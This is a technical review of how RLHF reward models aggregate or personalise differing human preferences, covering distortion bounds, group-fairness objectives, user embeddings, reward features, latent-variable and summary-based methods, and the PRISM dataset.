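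Developers often have several people judge each pair of responses but record only the majority's choice, which further disadvantages minorities before the reward model is fitted. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins both of its votes, so it returns to the top. With large enough panels, A would beat B every time in the recorded data, and the 43% of choices that went to B would disappear.

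Real reward models cannot set each response's score independently, because they use the same parameters to score all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues showing that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response above another even if every user prefers the second. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing what training would produce without constraints like this one.

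Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, pooling does recover the average utility ranking if users' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary noise in people's judgements could fit that description. The mortgage example doesn't, because the people who value A least are the ones who value B most. The paper's own example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because the people who hold them would have the most influence.

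Borda counts also reward insincere voting. A user in the majority who wants A to win could claim to prefer C to B. If everyone in the majority did this, B's count would fall to about 0.35 and A would win easily.

### Scoring with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

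$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\tau(a)^2+\tau(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about the response, or judged it by different standards. More data need not make the spread shrink, since it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

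They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's training data did not include which criterion each labeller had used. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. So the method detected the conflict in the combined data.

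They then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, the version with fixed scores preferred the harmful response for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These figures cover only reward models, not text from a trained policy.

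If the model had the correct ranges in the mortgage example, scoring each response by the bottom of its range would pick B. It could not learn the ranges from that one pair, because many combinations of means and spreads predict 57%. It has to infer them from patterns across many pairs and from the assumed shape of the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous single comparisons, however many it has. The policy also cannot determine from a wide spread which user wants which response.

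### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average utility any allowed policy could reach}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the mortgage example, a policy that always writes A has a ratio of 0.65/0.56, or about 1.16. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. Both policies in the ratio give every user the same mix of responses.

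Their analysis takes one prompt at a time. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, every user follows the Bradley–Terry rule with the same sharpness, the policy can take any form, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. They limit how far the policy can move from the starting model with a cap on KL divergence, and prove that a KL penalty is equivalent. The bounds depend on

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

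which is about 2.5 at $s=5$ and close to $s/2$ when $s$ is large.

| Method | Worst case with no KL limit | Worst case with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least $D(s)$ | At least $D(s)$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D(s)$ | $D(s)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(s)^2$, about 6.4 at $s=5$; at least about $s$ when $s$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $s$, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

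Some loss is unavoidable because different populations can produce identical data. Suppose there are many responses, one of which is special. A fifth of users value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At $s=5$, users split almost exactly evenly on every pair of responses, so the comparisons don't reveal which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, while each of the others averages 0.08. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will nearly always guess wrong and lose a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

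More choices from each user could distinguish the two populations, if the method records which user made each choice. Suppose every user in the mortgage example judges A against B twice, independently. In the divided population, 79% would choose the same answer both times. In the population where everyone slightly prefers A, only 51% would. Neither RLHF nor Nash learning uses this information, and Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to both methods when each user gives several comparisons.

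*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced *Nash learning*, which replaces the single score with a game between two policies. Each policy generates a response, and the response that people would prefer more often wins. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. This works even when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a pattern that no set of scores can represent.

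The proof of its bound is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the average win rate of one policy over another is at most

$$\frac12 + s\big(L\,U_1 - \ell\,U_2\big), \qquad L=\frac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(s)-\frac12}{s},$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the policies' average utilities. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So $L\,U_1$ is at least $\ell\,U_2$, and the ratio $U_2/U_1$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(s)$. RLHF compares each response with the pool instead of directly with the best one. The proof then has to go through the pool, and picks up the factor twice.

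A method with a better worst case can still do worse in a particular case. In an example with answers A, B and C, Nash learning with no KL limit always outputs A, because A beats both B and C. RLHF, following the Borda count, would always output B, which has higher average utility than A.

The exponential loss in the table also arises only in special circumstances. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, one response appears in nearly every comparison, but the starting model almost never writes it. The other responses' scores therefore depend on how they compare with a response the policy will hardly ever produce. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. When the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's output, and training clips extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion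 to $s$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies another obstacle for DPO-style training when the data record how different types of user judged each pair. With more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy for the average user only if it discards every pair on which the types disagree, which can leave very little data. In the mortgage example, a unanimous panel of seven majority and three minority users would correctly favour B, choosing it 90 times as often as A, but the panel would be unanimous only about once in 150,000 tries. Fitting separate reward models and averaging them wastes less data.

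### Protecting the worst-off group

Average utility can be high while one group gets almost nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look at each group separately. A group's *alignment gap* is the difference between what it would get from a policy trained on its own reward and what it gets from the shared policy, after subtracting the KL penalty from each. They prove a lower bound of the form

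$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $c$ depends on the features the reward model uses. Small, unusual groups are the hardest to serve. In the mortgage example the gap is about 4.7 for the minority and 0.05 for the majority, in units of reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result is narrow. When groups want different things, no single policy can serve every group as well as that group's own policy would. This limit also applies to the policy their method produces.

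Their method starts by sorting users into groups. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, refits each reward model to its users, and repeats. It then trains one policy to raise the result for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes to test how a shared reward model treats a minority. With equal groups, the model was right on 66.8% of one group's pairs and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model was right on 71.6% of that group's pairs but only 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance. The step that sorts users into groups placed every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

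The evidence on generated text is weaker. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the base model's on 50 prompts. For the two groups above, the policy trained with the worst-off objective won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. The policy trained with a shared reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when the reward model was trained on a ten-to-one mix, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the mix was equal. The equal mix is the fairer comparison because the groups used for the worst-off method were apparently equal in size. Differences of a few points on 50 prompts could be chance, and no real users took part.

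In another experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. The shared reward model produced long, positive reviews. The worst-off objective produced short, positive ones, which suited both groups because their wishes did not conflict.

The worst-off objective is hard to apply when users' wishes conflict, because preference pairs fix only the differences between scores and so cannot show which of two groups is worse off. Suppose the mortgage system sets the reward for each group's less-preferred answer to zero. Ignoring the KL penalty, it then maximises the objective by giving A 77% of the time. If it sets the reward for each group's favourite to zero instead, that figure falls to 23%. Someone therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice can affect the result more than the data does.

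### A better compromise or separate answers

With the true utilities, the options in the mortgage example compare as follows. The last three rows ignore the KL penalty.

| What the system does | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the shared reward (A 95% of the time) | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Gives everyone the best single answer, B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
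| Raises the worst-off group (A 38% of the time) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gives each group its preferred answer | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Changing how the system combines preferences can move it among the first three rows, but reaching 0.86 requires knowing, when a user asks, which group they belong to. Nash learning, distributional scores and the worst-off objective can all improve the compromise, but none of them personalises the text.

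*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. The policy takes a user's groups as input, and a user can belong to several. It is trained on one comparison per user, and the same guarantee, $D(s)$, holds for every group, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. But the groups have to be chosen in advance, and small ones need more data. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the worst case is no better than before.

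The researchers also measured the loss on real preferences, though for coffee rather than text. They simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, and used held-out ratings as utilities. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the group-aware version, both small losses. Worst-case bounds describe populations constructed to make a method perform badly, so they don't show how much a typical system loses, which depends on how much its users differ.

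Sharing a reward model also has an advantage that the worst-case bounds leave out, because they assume unlimited data. In the earlier example, everyone values A just 0.06 more than B. If each user made 15 choices between the two, about 28% of users would pick B more often by chance. Separate reward models would wrongly rank B above A for these users, while a model fitted to a thousand users' choices would almost never make this mistake. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Pooling the data biases the reward against people who differ from the rest, while splitting it makes each person's reward depend on a few noisy choices. They propose using everyone's data to learn which features of a response matter, and each user's data only to learn how much weight to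 give them.

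## How can a reward model be fitted to individual users?

Park and colleagues' proposal is one of several ways to split a reward model into shared and user-specific parts. All of them replace the shared score $r(x,y)$ with a score $r(x,y,u)$ that also depends on the user $u$. They differ in how much of the model developers fit separately to each user, which ranges from all of it to none. When developers fit less, each user has to supply fewer judgements, but the system relies more on that user resembling the people in the training data.

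### A separate model for each user

At one extreme, developers fit a separate reward model $r_u(x,y)$ to each user's pairs and share nothing between users. Such a model could in principle represent any taste, and other people's choices could not distort it. But it would have to learn everything about good text from one person's choices. PRISM has about 22 pairs per user, and a network with billions of parameters can fit so few choices in many ways that give different predictions for the user's next choice.

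Storage is a problem too. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so separate models for a thousand users would take up about 12 terabytes. A new user would get nothing useful until they had made a great many choices, and nobody could tell what they like by looking at the parameters. Developers can reduce the number of choices needed by starting every user's model from the same trained model and changing it only a little, but that is already a form of sharing between users.

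### An embedding for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed *P-RLHF*, which keeps one language model for everybody and gives each user an *embedding*, a block of numbers that training adjusts to fit that person's choices. The system places the embedding in front of the prompt, and the language model processes it like extra words, although the numbers need not correspond to real words. In one experiment the embedding was ten vectors long. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers, that comes to about 41,000 numbers per user.

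Each embedding is the sum of a generic part and a personal offset:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u.$$

A new user gets $e_0$ alone, so the model treats them like people in general. If they have written a description of themselves, the system adds that text, which people can read, unlike an embedding. In a second version, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of $K$ embeddings that all users share, so the system stores only $K$ numbers per person.

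Li and colleagues skip the explicit reward model and train the policy with *P-DPO*, a personalised form of DPO. Let

$$\Delta_u = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and let $\Delta_0$ be the same quantity with the generic embedding in place of the user's own. The loss is

$$L_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_u) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_0)\big].$$

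Each preference pair is therefore used to train both the embedding of the person who made the choice and the generic embedding. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two. At $\alpha=0$ the loss is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha=1$ the model gets no training for users outside the training data.

Li and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the embeddings could pick up opposite tastes. They replaced the real choices of ten annotators from the Reddit summaries, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained policy wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because under the Bradley–Terry rule someone who always picks the shorter response has an unlimited preference for brevity. But a real person who always picked the shorter summary would still want a summary, so a model can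 predict every choice between existing texts and still write something useless.

The test with real users is small. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on PRISM with P-DPO and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of an ordinary DPO model that received the same written descriptions. Depending on the version, P-DPO won 62–66% of 76 comparisons, with a standard error of at least 5 points and ties counted as wins for both sides. Ten of the 20 users were new to the system and had no personal embedding, so any advantage for them must have come from something else. A version that learned only from choices, without the descriptions, won 51% on the same 20 users and 65% on 256 conversation turns from 70 users.

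### Shared features and personal weights

Users can share much more if their tastes differ only in how much they value the same few qualities. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, have a language model output $d$ numbers for each response instead of one score. They call these numbers *reward features*, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$. A user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

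$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Developers first train the features and the raters' weights together, on preference pairs labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights. This is logistic regression, so the fitting can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With 32 features, the system stores 32 weights per user.

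Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and a new user compares four pairs of responses. If they never make a mistake, each choice rules out some of the possible weights:

| Response A compared with response B | User picks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point briefer, equally warm | A | Brevity has a positive weight |
| Equally brief, 1 point warmer | A | Warmth has a positive weight |
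| 1 point briefer, 1 point colder | A | Brevity matters more than warmth |
| 1 point briefer, 2 points colder | B | Brevity matters less than twice as much as warmth |

The user's four choices have narrowed the ratio of the weights to between 1 and 2. The model can now rank many new pairs correctly, including pairs on unrelated topics if the user wants the same things on those topics.

Real choices are noisier. If the true weights are 1.5 for brevity and 1 for warmth, a user who follows the Bradley–Terry rule will make all four of these choices only 23% of the time. Ten rounds of the same four comparisons would give standard errors of roughly 0.6 for the brevity weight and 0.4 for warmth. The fitted model would still have about an 11% chance of misranking a pair like the third, where one response is briefer and the other is warmer.

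*LoRe* (low-rank reward modelling) has almost the same design. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of basis rewards shared by all users, with a weight on each basis for every user. "Low-rank" refers to a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each response. If a few bases account for everyone's rewards, this table is the product of two much smaller ones. In the paper's description, the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so a user who dislikes warmth cannot have a negative weight on it, and the model needs a separate basis for coldness. To serve a new user, LoRe keeps the bases fixed and optimises the weights on that user's pairs.

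Keeping track of who made each choice during training matters. Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting only the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model for each user, which did no better than the shared model. The reason may be that opposing preferences cancel out when users' choices are pooled. If half the users like warmth and half dislike it equally, the warmer response wins half the time, so detecting warmth does not help a shared reward model predict choices. Refitting the last layer cannot recover a quality that the rest of the network has not learned to represent.

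Barreto and colleagues used synthetic users in their main experiments. They defined 13 measurable qualities of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and gave each user a like or dislike for every one. The reward model, built on the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B, was not given these qualities and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. Small networks fitted to each user in place of the weighted sum also did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for ten examples.

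They then used the features to pick the best of up to 40 responses generated by larger models. The personalised choice beat the shared model's choice more often as the number of candidates grew. This tests the selected text as well as the predictions. However, they used the synthetic user's own formula to decide which response was better, so the test is not evidence that people would like the selected responses.

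The weighted sum also suits these users unusually well, because Barreto and colleagues defined the users' tastes as weighted sums. In another experiment, existing reward models stood in for users. Each had learned from real people's preferences, but represented an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. With 50 examples from each stand-in, reward features then matched or beat the shared model in most cases. They conjecture that the advantage would be greater with the real people behind these models, whose tastes vary more. But real people's choices are also noisier, which could reduce it.

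### The trade-off between bias and variance

Whether a personal weight is worth fitting depends on how far the user is from the average and how many choices they have made. Take warmth alone, and suppose the average user is indifferent to it. A shared weight of 0 will be wrong by the same amount for someone who likes warmth, however much data there is. This error is *bias*. A weight fitted to $n$ choices by that person has no such systematic error in large samples, but it varies with the accidents of those choices. If the person picks the warmer of two responses with probability $p$, this *variance* is approximately

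$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

when the responses differ by one point of warmth and nothing else. Setting it equal to the square of the bias gives the point at which the personal weight becomes more accurate on average:

| How often the user picks the warmer response | Bias of the shared weight | Choices needed before a personal weight is better |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | About 5 |
| 62% | 0.5 | About 17 |
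| 55% | 0.2 | About 100 |

Although the approximation is crude for the first row, the table shows that with PRISM's 22 pairs, a personal weight improves predictions for strong tastes and worsens them for mild ones. Adding features makes the shortage of data worse, because the same few choices then have to determine more weights. Removing features introduces a different bias. If the model includes only brevity and warmth, it cannot represent someone's preference for answers with sources, however many choices they make.

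Developers can combine the shared weight with the personal one. If users' weights on warmth vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best mix gives the personal estimate a share of about $n/(n+16)$ after $n$ choices. With 22 choices, the split is 58% personal estimate and 42% population average. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier feature-based methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation.

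The training data involve a similar trade-off between the number of raters and the number of choices from each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in training can be from its loss across the whole population. With $m$ raters and $n$ choices from each, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

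$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between choices by the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more choices per rater reduces only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$ to the bound. Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, and developers can pay for 10,000 judgements. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.043 with 100 raters making 100 choices each, 0.011 with 1,000 raters making ten each, and 0.006 with 10,000 raters making one each.

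That does not make one choice per rater a good design for personalisation. The bound concerns how well a given model's training loss reflects its performance on the population, not whether a rater's weights can be learned from a single choice. The mortgage example showed that, with only one choice from each rater, a divided population can look the same as a united one. To learn shared features, developers should probably recruit more people once each has made enough choices to reveal something about their taste.

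### When users differ enough to reveal the features

Having many raters does not help a reward model fit new users if the raters' tastes are too alike. Suppose one rater gives brevity and warmth weights of 1 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 2. Both raters' choices depend only on the sum of the two qualities. A model could learn the single feature "brevity plus warmth" and predict both raters perfectly, but it couldn't represent a new user who likes short, cold answers. Adding a rater with weights of 1 and −1 would let the model learn the difference between the qualities as well as their sum.

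Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem. Write each user's weights as a vector $\mathbf{w}_u$ and form the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathbf{w}_u\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\big].$$

The population is diverse enough if $G$ has full rank, meaning that the users' weights together cover every direction in the space of features. This requires at least as many users as features. With the first two users above, every entry of $G$ is 2.5, so the rank is 1. Adding the third user raises the rank to 2. Kang's exact condition is weaker, since the users need only cover directions that could change which response is best for somebody.

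The theorem concerns *regret*, the reward that users lose when the system's top-ranked response is not their true favourite. Kang considers a system that repeatedly shows responses, observes choices and refits the features and weights. If the population is diverse enough, the total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Without enough diversity, the total regret of any learner in a broad class eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a matching result for learning from a fixed dataset, the number of judgements needed to get the regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

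These results assume that a weighted sum of shared features describes everyone's reward exactly, and that each user's favourite response scores higher than the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The margin makes the claim that diversity is necessary hard to interpret. If a mistake about the features barely changes any current user's scores, it cannot change which response ranks first, so it is unclear how the diversity condition could fail while the margin holds. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets reaches the fast rate without assuming diversity. Gaps in the features would matter more for new users, but the theorems cover a fixed set of users.

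Kang's evidence comes from a 400,000-round simulation with ten users and ten features. Regret accumulated mostly at the start and then almost stopped growing, as the theorem predicts. The simulated population met the diversity condition, so the experiment does not show what happens when that condition fails. Each user also made about 40,000 choices, far more than any real person would.

Even when the users are diverse, training does not label the features it learns. Weights of 1.5 on brevity and 1 on warmth produce exactly the same scores as weights of 1.25 on "brevity plus warmth" and 0.25 on "brevity minus warmth", so training can settle on either pair of features, or on other mixtures. Barreto and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum should make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, which is true once someone has worked out what the features measure.

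### A vector inferred from past choices

Fitting weights to every new user takes a separate round of optimisation. *Variational preference learning* (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a network to do that work in advance. An *encoder* processes a user's past pairs $D_u$ and outputs a normal distribution $q$ over a vector $z$, called a *latent variable* because nobody observes it directly. A second network, the decoder, then computes the reward $r(x,y,z)$. Training maximises

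$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second pulls every user's distribution towards the same standard normal distribution, with strength $\kappa$, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. For a new user, the system runs the encoder on their pairs without further training. It stores only the resulting distribution, whose numbers have no human-readable labels.

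VPL can fail by not using $z$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often gave every user the same distribution, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The decoder still received the prompt and response, so it could predict the average user's choices without any information about the individual, and VPL then worked as a single reward model shared by all users.

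Kim and Kim tested VPL on UltraFeedback-P, a dataset of synthetic users who each value one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and choose according to GPT-4's scores for it. With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight they tried, and its accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B was 57.0%, against 57.1% for a shared reward model. With two types, it sometimes avoided collapse, but its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the shared model, so distinguishing users does not necessarily improve predictions of their choices. The penalty cannot fully explain the collapse, because all the weights were tiny, at most 0.00003, and with two types of user the encoder collapsed completely at the smallest one. Kim and Kim also blame noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing long texts into one vector.

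To test for collapse, they simulated a user with opposite preferences by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, then ran the encoder again. When VPL worked, the mean of $z$ changed sign and its variance stayed the same. When it had collapsed, neither the mean nor the variance changed. The reward-feature example has the same symmetry, since a user who makes the opposite choice every time has weights of −1.5 and −1 instead of 1.5 and 1.

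*Swap-guided preference learning* builds this symmetry into training. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance for the real user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the opposite one, it adds the penalty

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The penalty is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. An encoder that gives both users the same non-zero mean pays the full first part. Kim and Kim also reshape the normal distribution into a more flexible one, keeping the information that reverses under a swap separate from the information that doesn't. Finally, they let the decoder rely more on $z$ when it carries a clear signal of the user's taste.

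The repaired method did not collapse in any of their tests. With four types of user, it predicted choices with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the shared model. With two types, the gain was only about 1 point. No real users took part, and these figures don't measure the quality of generated text. Reward features, which don't need an encoder, may do about as well as VPL. Barreto and colleagues reproduced Poddar and colleagues' UltraFeedback test as closely as they could, and reward features scored 61.6%, compared with the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported.

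Lee and colleagues' own method combines the two designs. Its encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution and multiplies these together, so the more certain distributions count for more. The method then compares the result with a distribution for each shared basis and gives the nearest bases the most weight. It needs no optimisation for a new user, and it can use patterns common among other people when a user has made few choices. They report that it predicted users' choices better than VPL and LoRe did on three datasets, including PRISM.

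The method multiplies the distributions, which narrows the result with every new comparison, even when the comparisons conflict. Yet Lee and colleagues argue that the system should be less certain about someone whose choices are spread across several styles. The conflict can still show up as weights spread over several bases, and training gives less influence to pairs on which those bases disagree.

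### A description in words

The user representation can also be ordinary text. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced *PLUS*, in which one language model writes a short summary $z$ of a user's history and a reward model reads it alongside the prompt and response. The probability that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

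$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1\mid z)-r(x,y_2\mid z)\big).$$

Neither model contains anything specific to one user. The system stores the summary, which the user can read and correct. A new user needs only some past conversations, which don't have to include explicit preferences.

An accurate summary of a user may be useless for predicting their choices. "Likes short answers and a friendly tone" is more useful for deciding what to write next than "asked about mortgages and dog training", even if both are true. Nam and colleagues found that summaries from untrained models, including GPT-4, often missed the details that mattered. They train the summariser by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice. The reward is −0.22 if a summary leads the reward model to give that choice a probability of 80%, and −0.69 if the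 summary doesn't help and the probability is 50%. Training alternates between the two models, so that the reward model learns to use the summaries while the summariser learns to write summaries that improve the reward model's predictions.

Giving the reward model the user's whole history would avoid the need for a summary, but it makes every prompt longer, and Nam and colleagues report that it did worse when the topic changed. They say that PLUS improved accuracy over a shared reward model by 11–77%. These must be relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 88.5% would count as 77%. The data included synthetic users, half of whom preferred to talk about dogs and half about cats, so a shared model had little chance of predicting their preferences.

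Nam and colleagues also tested PLUS on PRISM's real users. GPT-4o with a summary of the user won 72% of comparisons against GPT-4o without one. This comparison evaluates generated text, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of training the summariser, because the losing model had no information about the user.

A readable summary may not explain the reward model's scores. The summariser is rewarded only for summaries that help predict choices, so a phrase could affect the scores in a way that its ordinary meaning does not suggest. This could be tested by editing the summary and checking whether the scores change as a reader would expect.

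*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach through prompting. A language model proposes reasons for a user's past choices, checks them, and turns them into a description of the person. The system then adds the user's most informative earlier interactions to the prompt. These prompts raised the accuracy of language models acting as judges by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots.

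### Synthetic users and real ones

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What developers fit to each user | What a new user supplies | Can a person read it? | Users in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | The whole model | Many preference pairs | No | None |
| P-RLHF | An embedding | A written description, if any | Only the description | Simulated users, GPT-4 profiles and PRISM participants |
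| Reward features | One weight per feature | A few dozen pairs | Only if someone can name the features | Synthetic users and reward models |
| VPL and its swap-guided repair | Nothing | Past pairs | No | Synthetic users |
| PLUS | Nothing | Past conversations | Yes | Synthetic users and PRISM participants |

Synthetic users tend to make personalisation easier, because their tastes are stable and the groups are designed to disagree. Li and colleagues, for example, used six GPT-4 profiles, each with one fixed preference, such as for concise or unfriendly responses. With these profiles, P-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4, compared with at most 66% on PRISM.

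On those profiles, P-DPO also won 70% of comparisons against a model whose prompt stated the user's exact preference, although P-DPO had learned the preference only from choices. Both versions used Tulu-7B, and the prompted one had no preference training, so a newer model that follows instructions better might close the gap. The judge picked winners using the same GPT-4 instructions that defined each user's taste.

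There is less evidence from real annotators, and it mostly concerns predictions of their choices. SynthesizeMe's benchmark covers 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the broadest test of real people's choices among these methods. Lee and colleagues also used PRISM, and they count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in it. P-DPO's results for generated text on PRISM come from GPT-4o playing each user, so they have the weaknesses of using a language model in place of people.

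## Do personalised reward models predict real people's preferences?

So far, personalised reward models have predicted real people's preferences only slightly better than a shared model, if at all. Some beat a shared model by a wide margin when the users are synthetic, but with real people the gains have been a few points of held-out accuracy, or nothing. The methods or the data could be at fault, or people may not have stable individual preferences about text. Many of the tests on real people use PRISM or a newer dataset called Community Alignment.

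### Who judged what

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The UK and US samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the dataset as a whole leans White, Western and educated. Most participants had six conversations on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about something tied to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four language models, instructed to use no more than 50 words, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions.

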